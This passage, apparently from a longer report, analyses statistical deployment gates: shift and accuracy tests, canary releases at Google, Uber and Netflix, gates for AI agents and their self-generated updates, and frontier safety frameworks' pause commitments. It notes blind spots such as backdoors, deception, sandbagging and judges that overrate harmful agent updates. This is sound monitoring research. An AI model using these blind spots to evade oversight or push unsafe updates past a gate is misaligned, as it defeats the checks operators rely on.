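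With a tolerance, the test can also miss rare but disastrous changes. The network's outputs for any two replies differ by less than 1, so if one reply in 1,000 changes, the distance is less than 0.001, well within a tolerance of 0.0038, however dangerous the new reply is. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find backdoors, which are harmful behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger. They also note that scoring deception or deliberate underperformance on tests is difficult and may be unsolved.

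### Estimating accuracy without labels

Pouget and colleagues use a non-inferiority test, which reverses the usual null hypothesis. They assume that accuracy has fallen by more than the permitted margin and clear the model only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

The choice of null hypothesis matters most when data are scarce. Suppose accuracy was 90%, the permitted fall is 2 percentage points, and each sample contains 500 labelled cases. If accuracy has dropped to 86%, an ordinary performance test with alpha at 0.05 misses this drop about 75% of the time and lets the model continue. The reversed test would wrongly clear the model less than 1% of the time, but it would also clear an unchanged model only 28% of the time. Clearing an unchanged model 80% of the time would take about 2,800 labelled cases in each sample.

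The suitability filter has no labels for the new data, so it estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. A second model, trained on labelled reference cases, uses 12 signals, such as the probability of the most likely answer, to estimate the chance that each new answer is correct. The filter then compares the average estimate for the new cases with the average for reference cases.

This fails if the deployed model is confidently wrong. Suppose the filter correctly estimates 90% accuracy on the reference data but estimates 89% on new data when the truth is 80%. With an allowed drop of 2 points and enough cases, the filter clears the model. Pouget and colleagues state that nobody can guarantee a limit on such mistakes without knowing how far off the estimates are. They suggest labelling a small sample of new cases to find out. In the example, the estimate is 9 points too high, so the required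 estimated accuracy should be 97% instead of 88%. This correction works only if the labelled cases are representative, and it requires some of the labelling that the filter was meant to avoid.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with a margin of zero. The filter never cleared the model in the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, but it made some mistakes when the fall was smaller. This is weaker evidence than 29,000 independent experiments would provide, because the experiments reused 46 sets of new images with three trained models and many divisions of the reference data. The method is also designed only for input shifts, so it offers no protection against the resistant bacteria.

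### Measuring disagreement

Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement between models as a sign of lost accuracy. Their method, D3M, trains a model whose final layer represents a range of plausible settings. At each check, it samples many versions of the model from this range and finds the one that disagrees most often with the main model. The gate raises an alarm if this disagreement rate is unusually high compared with the rates on reference data. If versions that fit the training data about equally well give different answers on new cases, the training data did not determine those answers, and the main model's may be wrong.

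Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to make models less accurate. The table shows how often D3M and three other methods detected each shift from 50 new cases, with alpha set to 0.10. Like D3M, Detectron measures disagreement, but it needs the training data and further training each time it checks for a shift.

| Method | Heart patients at other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue scans from other hospitals |
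|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier test for any shift | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD test for any shift | 27% | 5% | 69% |

The new photographs closely resembled the old ones, so the two shift tests almost never detected the change, even though the model made more mistakes. For heart patients, however, the classifier test did best, and D3M's detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across repetitions.

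D3M was also good at ignoring harmless change. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. The model performed almost as well on records from later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm on them, less often than the methods they compared it with. When they trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the shift.

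D3M can hardly detect some harmful shifts. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the largest disagreement on new data is no greater than on the training data, the test's power is only of the order of alpha, however large the batch. Suppose version A of the model disagrees with the main model on 2% of old cases and 8% of new ones, while version B disagrees on 10% of old cases and 3% of new ones. Version A's disagreement has quadrupled, which may signal serious trouble, but D3M compares only the largest values, and these have fallen from 10% to 8%. A more accurate main model makes such a miss less likely, because it leaves less room for disagreement on the old data.

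The theory also assumes that the correct answer for each input has not changed. In the antibiotic example, every version would have been trained on records that predate the resistant strain, so they could all keep recommending the same drug after it has stopped working.

### Combining a few labels with many estimates

Zhang and colleagues have another model label most of the new cases and use a few true labels to correct its mistakes. In the simplest version, the estimate is:

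error rate = rate the labelling model finds in the unlabelled cases + (true rate − rate the labelling model finds) in the labelled cases

Suppose an AI judge finds errors in 8% of 10,000 replies. People check another 200 replies and find errors in 24 of them, or 12%. The judge flags 14 of those 24 and none of the other 176, so it misses errors in 10 of the 200 replies, or 5%. Adding this 5% to the judge's 8% gives a corrected estimate of 13%. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 if the operator used only the 200 checked replies.

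A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy. But the labelled replies must be a random sample of the new replies. If staff check only the replies that users complain about, the correction will usually be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small language model that answered questions. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled questions, and harder questions began at step 200. The average error rate since the start passed the permitted limit at about step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the true labels, did so at about step 530. In a similar test with noisy images, a method that used no true labels never raised the alarm.

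The gain over using true labels alone was modest here, but a better labelling model led to an earlier alarm. The alarm came at about step 450 on average with labels from GPT-4.1, compared with step 509 with labels from a much smaller model. The experiments mostly allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make the delays longer.

### Why keep a plain shift test?

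Tests for harm ignore many harmless changes, but they have to wait for labels, rely on scores, or make assumptions about how accuracy relates to something easier to measure. Labels can take a long time to arrive. In the hospital example from Nguyen and colleagues, it takes 14 days to confirm a prediction that a patient will survive, while a shift test can detect on the first day that a new kind of patient is arriving.

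A shift also matters because it can undermine earlier evidence of safety. Suppose a chatbot's safety test included 10,000 requests, 50 of them about medicines, and none of the replies to those 50 was harmful. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of its replies about medicines could still be harmful. If these questions make up 0.5% of traffic, harmful replies to them are at most 0.03% of all replies. If a pharmacy chain then starts using the chatbot and medicine questions rise to 20% of traffic, the upper limit becomes 1.2%, which is 40 times as high. The model hasn't changed and nobody has seen a harmful reply, but the safety test no longer shows that harmful replies are rare.

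The operator should respond to such an alarm by gathering new evidence. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* treats a shift alarm as a reason to update the reference, not as evidence of a fault. The paper checked only that the update procedure ran correctly, so it doesn't show that updating makes an outdated reference reliable again. For the chatbot, updating the reference sample would stop the alarms without making the replies safer. Before updating it, the operator should repeat the safety test with many more questions about medicines.

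Whether to pause the system until labels arrive depends on how often shifts are harmful. Suppose one detected shift in 20 is harmful and labels take 14 days to arrive. If the operator pauses after every alarm, each pause loses 14 days of service and prevents an average of 0.7 days of harm. Pausing is worthwhile only if a day of harm is more than 20 times as bad as a day without the system. If it isn't, the operator can keep the system running while staff urgently check a sample of new cases, or restrict only the types of request that have changed, such as those about medicines.

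## Who uses such gates, and what do they trigger?

Automatic gates are best established in releases of ordinary software, where a new version first serves a small share of traffic. Gates for AI agents are newer and have been tested much less. In medicine and in the safety policies of frontier AI companies, people still largely decide whether to pause.

### Software releases

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared program that Google uses to check hundreds of thousands of changes to its running systems every day. The release tool applies a change to part of a service, then calls the program to compare that part with another that still runs the old version. The program runs a series of checks, such as whether the new version crashes significantly more often, and the change fails if any check fails. Depending on the result, the release tool continues the release,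 restores the old version or alerts a person.

Davidovič and Beyer give no overall false-alarm rate, but with 200,000 changes a day, even a 1% rate would stop 2,000 harmless ones. To avoid this, the program records how often each check failed in similar releases and ignores failures that are typical. This lets it tolerate noisy measurements, but an engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous change can make the program accept the change's effects as normal.

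Davidovič and Beyer write that the program has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more of them. Those groups may also differ in other ways. The team considered ignoring some failed checks to measure the benefit, but expected no clear answer because many things affect how bad an outage becomes.

Uber's gate has an explicit error limit. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a schedule in which a feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. At each stage before the last, a random group of the same size does not get the feature. A sequential test, which allows repeated checks as data accumulate, compares the two groups. If it finds a significant difference, the developers get an alert, and they or the system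 can withdraw the feature. If it finds none, the feature reaches everyone only once the test has enough power to detect a loss of a specified size.

The test accounts for repeated use by the same person by randomly dividing users into groups and measuring how much the result changes when it leaves out each group in turn. The uncorrected test raised too many false alarms on Uber's data, but the corrected test kept the false alarm rate below its 5% limit.

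Zhao and colleagues then tried four schedules on a week of data from a feature that had done no harm. For each schedule, they split the users at random 200 times and ran the test every hour. The test raised a false alarm in 1% to 1.5% of trials. When they changed one group's results by an average of 5%, it detected the difference in 97% to 99% of trials, after an average of 44 to 58 hours. All the trials reused data from one rollout, so the rates could differ for other features.

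Netflix built its gate because developers kept rerunning tests designed to be run once. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian simulated this habit in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), comparing two identical versions after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised a false alarm in 64 of 100 simulations, and another standard test did so in 57. Their sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a chosen level, alpha, raised none.

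The Netflix test compares whole distributions, because an average can hide very long waits for a few users. In one real release, with alpha at 0.01, it took 65 seconds to detect that films and series were starting more slowly. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped titles from playing on some devices. Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. In both cases the gate alerted developers, who decided what to do next. Lindon and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it misses a fault.

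Continuous checking requires more data than a single planned analysis when nothing is wrong. Suppose developers want 95% confidence that the two distribution functions differ by no more than 5 percentage points at any value. A single analysis needs about 14,000 observations per version, according to formulas from Lindon and colleagues, while the sequential test may need about 52,000.

### Comparing two versions at the same time

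All three companies compare versions that run side by side, which avoids most of the problems that time trends cause. In the earlier example, daily variation in refusals caused false alarms on 41% of days. Giving two versions 10,000 random requests each from the same day would bring the false alarm rate back to about 5%.

The groups also need to grow together. Suppose 70% of visits to an app on Friday and 60% on Saturday lead to an order, with or without a new feature. The feature goes to 1% of users on Friday and 20% on Saturday, while the comparison group is 20% of users on both days. Over the two days, the order rate is 60.5% with the feature and 65% without it, so a harmless feature appears to lower the rate by 4.5 percentage points. Uber avoids this error by keeping the two groups equal in size.

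A side-by-side comparison can't detect a problem that affects both versions equally. If resistant bacteria make an antibiotic fail, the old and new versions of a hospital model will both still recommend it, and the gate will find no difference. Google's program checks only whether the new version is worse than the old one, so a version that passes may still be bad. Once everyone has the new version, a gate has to compare current data with past data, unless the operator keeps some users on the old version.

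### Gates for AI agents

An AI agent uses a model to carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools such as web search. It may take different steps each time it gets the same request, so a developer who changes its instructions has to test it many times to find out whether it has become worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents software that runs these tests and then deploys the new version, blocks it or refers it to a person.

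Each run passes or fails. AgentAssay compares the pass rates of the old and new versions and gives one of three verdicts:

- **Fail**, if the p-value is below alpha and the observed fall is at least δ, a size that the developer chooses.
- **Pass**, if the p-value is not below alpha and the test had enough power to detect a fall of δ.
- **Inconclusive**, in all other cases.

One failed scenario blocks the release. If none fails, but at least one is inconclusive or the tests covered too little of what the agent can do, a person decides whether to release it. This is better than a gate that treats every non-significant result as a pass.

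However, inconclusive verdicts may be common. Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario for routine checks. If the pass rate fell from 90% to 75%, a one-sided test with 30 runs of each version and an alpha of 0.05 would detect the fall only about 47% of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 106 runs of each version.

Even with unlimited runs, the gate wouldn't block every fall of size δ. When the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall is smaller than δ about half the time by chance, and the verdict is then inconclusive. Bhardwaj claims the full power for such a fall in a theorem, but the proof omits the condition on the observed size. A developer who wants the software to block a fall of 10 percentage points reliably should therefore set δ well below 10.

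Runs are also expensive. At $5 to $15 per complex run, testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In Bhardwaj's experiments, a sequential test needed an average of 22 runs instead of 100. But the agents passed every run in this comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the gate would catch a bad release.

AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints" of the agent's behavior, such as which tools it uses and how long its answers are. Bhardwaj reports that this test detected changes 86% of the time in one place and 79% in another. Every run passed, so a gate that acted on fingerprints alone would have blocked agents that were still completing their tasks.

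Some agents propose changes to their own instructions, memory or tools. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a gate for these updates. The operator freezes each update and tests it on fresh cases. The update must improve performance on at least one main goal by a worthwhile amount, as measured by the lower confidence bound, and no protected ability may fall by more than a set tolerance below a fixed earlier version. The update must also pass mandatory checks, such as checks on the agent's permissions. If the evidence is inconclusive, the current version stays.

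An update that passes then gets a trial with limited traffic or permissions. Under Lonkar's rule for repeated monitoring, the operator must use either a test that stays valid when checked repeatedly or a fixed operational limit, such as a maximum number of tool errors. The operator may not keep checking a confidence interval designed to be checked once. If the trial goes badly, the old version returns, but this can't undo an email or payment the agent has already sent.

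The gate also has to correct for an AI judge that overrates some updates, perhaps because of their style. In Lonkar's simulation, each series contained ten updates, each with an even chance of being harmful. Harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the judge overrated them by 0.25, so they appeared to raise it by 0.15. A gate that used the judge's scores without correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series. About three series would contain no harmful updates by chance, so the gate probably accepted at least one in every series that had any.

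In Lonkar's tests, which used no real agents, a gate that measured the judge's bias on separate cases accepted no harmful updates. But when the bias estimated from those cases was only 0.05, the same gate accepted a harmful update in every series. Measuring the bias also takes many cases. In one planning example, the first update needs about 85,000 cases for each measure of performance, and the tenth needs about 158,000.

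### A release gate without a statistical test

Many teams may prefer a simpler gate with fixed limits. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant whose gate has five, including success on at least 80% of tasks and 95% of safety tests. The gate promotes a build that meets every limit, rejects one that misses any limit badly, and holds near misses for engineers to examine.

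In 38 runs over four weeks, the gate promoted 36 builds, rejected two and held none, so the study gives no evidence on how well engineers handle near misses. The two rejected builds cited sources in only half of the cases that required them. Maiorano points out that the gate would have promoted both if it had not required a minimum citation rate. This is weak evidence for the requirement, because failing it was the only reason to count these builds as severe failures.

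Fixed limits are easy to understand, but they don't account for chance variation. Suppose the safety score comes from 50 prompts, so a build needs 48 passes to reach 95%. A build with a true pass rate of 97% would miss the limit about 19% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would meet it about 11% of the time. With 500 prompts, both errors would occur less than 1% of the time, so the operator can't know either error rate from the limit alone.

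### Medical AI

Few medical AI tools have a published monitoring plan, let alone an automatic gate. Dolin and colleagues, who propose a shift test followed by a performance test, write that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a post-deployment surveillance plan.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices approved from 1995 to 2023 and found that 9.0% of the approvals contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. The share with some kind of monitoring plan may be higher, because a manufacturer could monitor a device without such a study or have a plan that the public documents don't mention. The share with an automatic gate may well be much lower, since a surveillance study can run for years without any rule for when to stop using the device.

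### Frontier safety frameworks

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

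Stelling and colleagues found no company that set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without such a limit, a company can't decide in advance which test result would stop a release. A few frameworks did set numeric thresholds for capabilities. For example, a model would cross OpenAI's threshold for speeding up AI research if it helped produce a model generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months.

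The frameworks did contain commitments to pause, but these left a lot to judgment. On whether a company had a clear policy to halt development when its safeguards were insufficient, the highest score was 50%, which four companies received:

- **OpenAI** committed to halting further development at its critical capability level, but did not address withdrawing models already in use.
- **Anthropic** committed to pausing the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawing a deployed model as a last resort.
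- **Meta** committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- **xAI** wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" under certain conditions.

Google DeepMind was among the eight companies that scored lower. Most frameworks used phrases such as "as appropriate" about important actions like pausing, and often left unclear who made the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear reason. Companies keep revising their frameworks, so these findings apply to the 2025 versions.

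California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but vague commitments, such as a promise to act "as appropriate", are hard to violate.

A numerical limit would still leave some results undecided. Suppose a framework required a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and testers made 1,000 independent attempts. With a one-sided alpha of 0.05, the company could show that the rate is below 1% if at most 4 attempts succeeded, and above 1% if at least 16 did. A result from 5 to 15 would be inconclusive. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would get an inconclusive result about 56% of the time, so the framework would also have to state what happens in that case.

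### Should the gate or a person decide?

The main argument for a binding trigger is that people find reasons to continue when they have a lot to lose by stopping. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which engineers at Google ignored a failed check and released a broken version. A frontier company has far more at stake in a release. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic's framework let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. It is harder to justify ignoring a limit that was set before the results arrived, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it.

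People also take time to respond to alerts. In an earlier example, a chatbot that gave a million answers a day began to give 5,000 extra harmful answers a day. If the gate only alerts someone who takes eight hours to respond, users receive nearly 1,700 extra harmful answers in the meantime, or about 17 if the faulty version serves only 1% of traffic.

The case for human review is that a test doesn't measure whether a change is good. Davidovič and Beyer give the example of a new version that takes twice as long to handle each request but does a much better job. Google's program would flag it in every region, and someone would have to clear it each time. Lonkar recommends human review for high-impact changes and cases where the judge may be unreliable, and treats a shift alarm as a reason to reassess the evidence. If a binding trigger keeps stopping a healthy system, the system's owner also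 has a good excuse to remove the trigger.

The published gates differ most in what they do when the evidence is unclear.

| Gate | If it finds a problem | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Google's program | The release tool restores the old version or alerts a person | The change passes unless a check fails |
| Uber's rollout | Developers get an alert, and they or the system can withdraw the feature | Only some users have the feature until the test has enough power |
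| Netflix's test | Developers get an alert | The test continues for its planned time |
| AgentAssay | The software blocks the release | A person decides |
| Lonkar's proposal | The current version stays | The current version stays |
| Maiorano's fixed limits | The gate rejects the build | Engineers examine near misses |

The two sides are easy to reconcile for a new release, because the gate can stop it automatically and a person can then decide whether to resume it. The old version keeps serving users while that person investigates, so a false pause does little more than delay the release. AgentAssay works roughly this way by default, because most release pipelines treat its inconclusive verdict as a failure and stay stopped until someone acts.

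The choice is harder for a system already in use. The older version may have the same fault, or a hospital may depend on the system and have no good substitute. An automatic shutdown could then do more harm than the shift. The operator can prepare a smaller automatic response, such as restricting the affected requests or requiring a doctor to confirm each recommendation, and leave the decision on a full shutdown to a named person with a deadline. If that person doesn't decide in time, the smaller response should stay in place, since otherwise the operator could lift it by ignoring the alarm.
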